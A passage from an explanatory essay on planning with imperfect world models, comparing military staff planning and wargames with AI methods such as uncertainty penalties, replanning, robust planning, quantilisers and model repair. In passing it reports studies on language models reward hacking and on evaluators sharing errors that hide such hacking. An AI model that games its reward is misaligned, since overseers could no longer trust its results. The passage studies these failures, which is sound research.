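Adding agents helps most when they make different mistakes. If five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a threat, and their errors are independent, all five will overlook it about 0.03 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one language model with the same blind spot, they may all overlook it 20 per cent of the time. KataGo had a similar problem when it trained against copies of itself.

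### More knowledge, less visibility

A language model can describe an enemy in ways that a node diagram cannot. In Payne's games, the models wrote about their opponents' reputations, bluffs and appetite for risk. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffing might be hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike. An ONA database could have included these details only if an analyst had thought to enter them.

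Yet Gemini still predicted a threat rather than a strike, and it lost. Blue's staff in Millennium Challenge had also recorded the crucial clue and failed to act on it. A language model can therefore describe the enemy more fully than a diagram does without producing a better plan. COA-GPT's plans contain only orders to friendly units, so most of that extra knowledge cannot enter them directly.

A language model's assumptions are also harder to find, because they are spread across billions of parameters. An ONA entry recorded why an analyst had linked a power station to a headquarters, so a sceptical officer could check the link. A language model can give reasons for a forecast, but those reasons may not be what produced it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to improve its forecasts, and it went on making the same kind of error.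 COA-GPT's doctrine is an exception, because it is in the prompt, where an officer can read and change it. Gallitelli describes the model as trained on this doctrine, which would have made the doctrine much harder to inspect.

Staffs can learn about a plan's hidden assumptions by changing one fact and seeing whether the plan changes. Vidra and colleagues used this method to find that their program stored a description of each scenario's framing but never used it. An officer could similarly tell a language model that the enemy commander has lost contact with his capital, and see whether it still predicts that his minelayers will stay in port. This would reveal assumptions behind the prediction, but not whether they are right.

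Checking that requires forecasts about real opponents. Payne's models forecast only each other's behaviour, and their reasoning may be more alike than that of two hostile governments. Past wars could also serve as tests, but a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes. If a staff asks a model to forecast Milosevic's reaction to the bombing of 1999, it may get the right answer through recall rather than prediction.

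## Ways to plan with a model known to be wrong

A staff that cannot check its forecasts against a real opponent still has to choose a plan. Engineers who build AI planners often have the same problem, and have developed several ways to use a model without fully trusting it. The planner can avoid plans whose results are uncertain, look only a short way ahead, choose a plan that works under several models, or stop searching for a better plan sooner. It can also collect information that corrects the model.

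*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compared some of these remedies on one task. In 148 problems, a simulated agent had to go through a door between two rooms and reach a goal shown in a picture. The planner used a world model to predict the results of 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, and used them to generate the next 300. After 30 rounds, the agent carried out the final plan without replanning. The model predicted that each action would move the agent half as far as it did, because the positions recorded in its training data did not match the pictures.

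| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39 per cent |
| Twice as many rounds | 28 per cent |
| Three times as many candidates | 45 per cent |
| Search stopped after 11 rounds, when success peaked | 56 per cent |
| Penalty when five models disagree | 61 per cent |
| Penalty when a plan contradicts its own predictions | 76 per cent |
| Standard search with a corrected model | 82 per cent |

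After the eleventh round, further searching improved the predicted result but worsened the real one. Correcting the model worked best, although its lead over the better penalty may be due to chance.

### Penalising uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reward. Their planner learns from a fixed set of records and cannot run new trials, much like a staff planning against a country it has never fought. It maximises the total of

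r − λu,

where r is the reward for an action, u is an estimate of the model's error in predicting what the action will do, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a model gives plan A a value of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and plan B a value of 8 with an uncertainty of 1. If the planner subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each value, A scores 10 − 4λ and B scores 8 − λ, so B scores higher when λ is greater than two thirds. When λ is 1, for example, B scores 7 and A scores 6.

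If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a plan's penalised score cannot exceed what the plan actually earns on average. The planner may still miss a good plan. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of ten steps, the guarantee requires a λ of 9, so an error of about 11 percentage points in the predicted probabilities cancels the largest reward possible in a step. Yu and colleagues could not measure the true error, so in practice they estimated it from the variance that the model predicted.

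*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead. Whenever the agent tries something for which the model's accuracy is in doubt, the simulator sends it to a halt state, where it stays and collects a large negative reward. This method got the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with five for the best earlier method. It is stricter than MOPO, which lets a plan pass briefly through uncertain situations if the reward is high enough.

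Later experiments confirm that such limits can help. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used planning in a learned model to make an existing policy more robust, but the result performed worse than the original policy unless the planner cut off its predictions where several models disagreed.

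The penalty can make a policy too cautious. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between a policy's rewards in the world model and in a separate simulation, but also lowered its reward in the world model. Spieler and Behnke found that removing the penalty from their planner made little difference on three of four tasks. On the fourth, pressing a button, removing it raised success from 67 to 100 per cent, though with only three training runs this may be noise. The caution may not last after training, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data increased reward hacking when language models later learned from new attempts.

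### Confidently wrong

A penalty for uncertainty does nothing when the model is wrong and the estimate of its error is low. Engineers often estimate the error by training several models on the same kind of data and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three models of a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.8 times the normal level, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of ordinary runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

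The models disagreed so little because they all ignored how the block had just been moving. Their training data came from a floor with constant friction, where the current picture and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict what came next, so learning from the earlier motion would have improved their predictions little. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier pictures with copies of the current one, the models' errors barely changed. Adding more models would not help if they ignored the block's motion too. This was one task with three lightly trained models, but a fully trained version also ignored the motion.

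Models of people can share errors in the same way. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58 per cent of the variance in the errors of AI systems simulating people was common to all of them. Disagreement between the systems was still quite good at identifying unreliable comparisons. But among the comparisons that the researchers could settle, discarding the fifth with the most disagreement cut the share of wrong ones only from 63.7 to 54.8 per cent. A staff that asks five language models how Red's commander will react should therefore not treat their agreement as five independent opinions.

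Tian and colleagues' more successful penalty does not depend on disagreement. A small additional network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted situation to the next, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions do not add up to that movement. In the two-room task, this penalised the oversized actions that the faulty model made attractive. The penalty added at most about 3 per cent to planning time in their main tests, but had no significant benefit for planners that already worked well. It also cannot detect a plan that is consistent with its own predictions but still wrong, such as one that relies on the blackout frightening Red's commander into keeping his minelayers in port.

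### Planning a short way ahead

The slippery floor did change one simple measurement, roughly doubling the difference between the picture the model predicted and the actual picture. Planners get this measurement only after acting, so they can't use it to screen plans in advance, but a planner that acts in small steps gets it often.

Suppose a ship is making a ten-hour crossing, and its navigator's model leaves out a current that pushes the ship sideways at one kilometre an hour. If the navigator sets the course once, the ship misses the port by about ten kilometres. If he checks the ship's position every hour and sets a new course for the port, it misses by about one kilometre, even though his model still omits the current.

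In Tian and colleagues' two-room task, a version of the planner limited to ten rounds of search solved 54 per cent of the problems with its first plan. When it could make a second plan from wherever the agent had ended up, it solved 88 per cent. Spieler and Behnke's planner also replans often, but it looks only three steps ahead, so it is less likely to go beyond the model's safe horizon. It accounts for later effects by adding a learned estimate of the situation's value after the third step. If this estimate is wrong, the planner can keep replanning towards a bad outcome.

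Replanning also works only if the planner can recover from its mistakes. Correcting a ship's course is no use after it has hit a mine. The feedback has to measure the right thing, too. The Seventh Air Force had several years of feedback from the Ho Chi Minh Trail, but much of it was inflated truck counts.

Mattis's advice to state a purpose and leave the means to subordinates, a practice known as mission-type orders, is a military version of this remedy. In the Hondo operation, such an order might be to keep Red's minelayers in port so that tankers can pass. If Red's headquarters restarts its generators, the officer on the spot can jam its radios without waiting for a new plan. Mattis wanted commanders to rely on "constant feedback loops" and thought EBO had led American headquarters to demand a counterproductive amount of information. The stated purpose works much like the value estimate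 in Spieler and Behnke's planner, since it indicates which situations beyond the next few moves are worth reaching.

Mattis described these principles as tested in combat but cited no comparison with more centralised planning. Van Riper's Red force in Millennium Challenge worked in a similar way and surprised Blue, although Red also had the advantage of choosing when to attack. Delegating decisions weakens coordination. An officer who sinks a minelayer at a good moment may ruin talks he does not know about. Subordinates near the action can also be badly informed. The gunship crews over Laos were closer to the trucks than any headquarters but still overcounted their hits.

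### Preparing for the worst of several models

A planner that doubts its model can use a set of models and choose the plan with the best worst case. Researchers call this a robust decision process. In symbols, the planner looks for the policy π that maximises

min J(π, M), taken over every model M in the set,

where J is, as before, the policy's average total reward. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to compute such policies efficiently when the model's errors in different situations are independent of one another.

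This table gives invented estimates of how many days out of 30 each plan would keep the strait clear.

| Plan | Red's commander is cautious | He is bold | Local captains decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the power station | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| Guard Red's ports | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Press Red's leader through diplomacy | 26 | 12 | 8 |

A staff that is 80 per cent sure the commander is cautious, and splits the remaining 20 per cent equally among the other possibilities, expects 25.4 days from the strike and 21.4 from guarding the ports, so it chooses the strike. The worst case is 4 days for the strike, 18 for guarding the ports and 8 for the third option, so a robust planner guards the ports. If the commander is cautious, this choice yields eight fewer days than the strike would.

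Taking the worst case for each action separately can be too pessimistic. An inspector who did this would give each road a value of zero, because the smuggler might be on the other one. But the smuggler cannot avoid both roads at once, so inspecting at random guarantees some catches. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a method that uses only the lowest of many value estimates for each action. It proposes instead a set of value estimates that accounts for how the errors for different actions are related.

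The robust plan depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a far-fetched model in which guarding the ports provokes Red into laying mines from the air after three days, and the other plans do no worse than before, the robust choice changes to diplomacy. If the analyst leaves out a realistic model, the guarantee does not cover it. For example, a war plan for Iran that was robust to every possible loss of aircraft could still have failed because of tanker insurance.

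### Exploring many assumptions

In 2001, Davis recommended exploratory analysis as a less extreme approach for EBO. Analysts vary many assumptions together, such as warning time, force size and enemy morale, and record where a plan works and where it fails. They can then judge a new force by how many more situations it could handle, instead of by its result in one standard scenario.

This requires simple models. With ten assumptions and three possible values for each, there are 59,049 combinations, which a computer can run through easily. With 100 assumptions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to run. Davis wanted analysts to check the simple models against detailed simulations, human war games and historical evidence. He also wanted them to include morale and cohesion even when the numbers were rough, because leaving a factor out is the same as assuming it has no effect.

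One of his examples was an attempt to stop an invading army with long-range weapons alone. Attacking the front of the column appeared to fail if the enemy advanced along several roads, but the result depended on how many losses the enemy would take before stopping. When Davis allowed for poor morale among the invaders, the same strategy could stop them much earlier. He concluded that attacking the front was unlikely to do worse than the standard strategy and might do much better. Sending in ground troops early was riskier, because in the worst case the enemy could overrun them.

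Davis's method leaves the commander to decide how much risk to accept. He pointed out that Eisenhower accepted extreme risks for his airborne troops in the Normandy invasion because capturing a few bridges could keep German reserves away from the beaches. A strict worst-case rule might have kept those troops at home. Exploratory analysis covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary, so Davis also advised planners to expect surprises and design operations that could change while under way.

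### When every hypothesis is false

Ordinary Bayesian planners give each hypothesis a probability and update it as evidence arrives. This usually works if one of the hypotheses is true. If they are all false, the evidence can make the planner almost certain of one of them. Suppose a staff thinks Red lays mines at random, with a daily chance of either 10 or 50 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. In fact, Red lays mines only when the opposing fleet leaves. After 30 quiet days with the fleet present, the odds in favour of the 10 per cent hypothesis are about 45 million to one. The staff sends the fleet home because it now thinks mining is unlikely, and Red mines the strait.

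In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to learn and plan with a model known to be wrong. A hypothesis in this theory can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, instead of giving a probability for everything that might happen. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the planner chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across the set is highest.

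For example, a staff may know that Red's ports can load at most ten mines a day but have no idea how Red's commander thinks. If its minesweepers can clear 12 mines a day, it can keep up with Red's mining whatever he decides. The staff doesn't need a true model of the commander, but it relies on the partial hypothesis that Red can load at most ten mines a day. It loses the guarantee if Red starts loading mines somewhere else.

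The theory fits the military problem well, because engineers can often establish limits on what an enemy can physically do, even when nobody can predict what he will choose. But the work on it is mainly definitions and proofs, and the calculations are hard for large environments. If only a few limits are known, every plan may also have the same terrible worst case.

### Optimising less

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans that experienced officers might propose. It ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 10 per cent.

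A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of ordinary plans, which limits the harm from errors in the model or the objective. Any given plan is at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as under ordinary planning, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q at 10 per cent picks a disastrous one at most once in 1,000 times, and with q at 1 per cent at most once in 100. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because that plan may be a disastrous one.

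Quantilising also reduces the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, picking at random from the top tenth would lower the commander's expectation from 46 days to about 39, still above the true 30.

The drawback is that the planner usually passes over the highest-scoring plan, even when its score is right. The method also needs a reliable sample of ordinary plans. If officers routinely ignore civilian harm, the quantiliser starts from a high level of harm and may multiply it. The limit also weakens over repeated choices. With q at 10 per cent, ten separate decisions could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely, so sampling a whole plan at once is safer.

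Tian and colleagues' results support the idea of optimising less, although stopping a search early does not give a quantiliser's guarantee. The gain was 17 percentage points on the two-room task but only four when the agent was a robot arm moving a cube, and there was no gain on another two-room task. The researchers also had to find the stopping point by testing plans on separate problems, which an army usually cannot do.

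### Repairing the model

All these methods work around a model's errors, whereas Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried to correct them in RENEW. A judge compares two sequences of events imagined by the model and chooses the more realistic one. Training then raises the probability the model gives that sequence relative to the other. The wording of the question matters because a judge asked to choose the more successful sequence might reward an agent for reaching its goal through a wall.

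RENEW mainly uses comparisons from situations in which several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised accuracy in twenty-by-twenty mazes from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent, while comparisons from random situations raised it to 93.2 per cent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW reduced the original model's error by about a third, while comparisons from random situations made the model worse.

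These comparisons came from a program with access to the correct answer, so the results are probably better than they would be with human judges. Each comparison also contains little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded moves. Because RENEW relies on disagreement between the copies, it may miss errors they all share.

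People are good at noticing when an object passes through a wall, but much worse at judging how a government will respond to bombing. NATO's leaders misjudged Milosevic in 1999, so using their comparisons to correct a model of him would have made it less accurate.

New experience avoids this problem, but a cautious planner tends not to collect it where the model is weakest. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RECON, which trains two policies together. The main policy avoids uncertainty, while an explorer looks for uncertain situations from which the main policy can probably recover. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step training run, in short bursts. Its experience improves the world model that both policies share, and engineers then deploy only the main policy.

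Chen and colleagues compared RECON with a similar cautious method that had no explorer. In one maze, RECON's success rate was 100 per cent and the other method's was 41. When a robot arm had to close a tap, the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, and when the arm's actions were delayed, they were 85 and 5. RECON did slightly worse at pressing a handle, with 70 per cent against 75, and did worse under sudden disturbances on two tasks. Each result is an average of three training runs. When the researchers had the explorer seek uncertainty without regard to recovery, later performance fell, most clearly in the maze and a walking task.

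The explorer relies on the same imperfect model it is trying to improve when it estimates whether recovery is possible, which is risky outside a simulator. An army could similarly test its model with a small raid before committing to a campaign. But the enemy would also learn from the raid, and might change its defences before the campaign began.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table summarises how far each remedy helps with a wrong model, a responding opponent and an incomplete objective.

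| Remedy | Wrong model | Responding opponent | Incomplete objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise uncertainty | Helps if the error estimate is high where the model is wrong | Little help if old data make the model confident | No help |
| Replan often | Helps if feedback is quick and mistakes are reversible | Helps if the planner reacts faster than the opponent | No help if the feedback covers only the proxy |
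| Plan for the worst case | Helps if the set includes the truth | Helps if the set includes the opponent's reply | Helps only if the set also includes other objectives |
| Quantilise | Limits the harm | Limits the harm until the opponent prepares for ordinary plans | Limits the harm |
| Repair the model | Helps most, if the corrections are right | Helps until the opponent changes again | No help |

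Remedies for the same problem can overlap. In Tian and colleagues' cube task, the planner succeeded 64 per cent of the time with neither replanning nor the consistency penalty. Replanning alone raised this to 70 per cent, the penalty alone to 79, and the two together to 81. When a model is wrong, it therefore makes sense to start with whichever remedy is easiest to test.

An opponent who responds is harder to plan against, because several of these remedies rely on past data, as the inspector did when he retrained. Worst-case planning suits this case better because it needs only a list of what the opponent can do, not a forecast of what he will choose. Replanning can then handle some of the moves missing from the list, as long as the first surprise is not fatal.

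Few of the remedies help with an incomplete objective. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that when several judges share an error, neither their scores nor their disagreement can reveal it without an outside check. Five assessors who all measure days without mines will agree that the strike on the power station was a success. A quantiliser or Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on unusual situations would limit the risk to the hospital, but only relative to what planners ordinarily do. If one ordinary plan in 50 cuts off a hospital's power, a quantiliser with q at 10 per cent may do so up to one time in five. To remove the cause, someone still has to add the patients to the objective.
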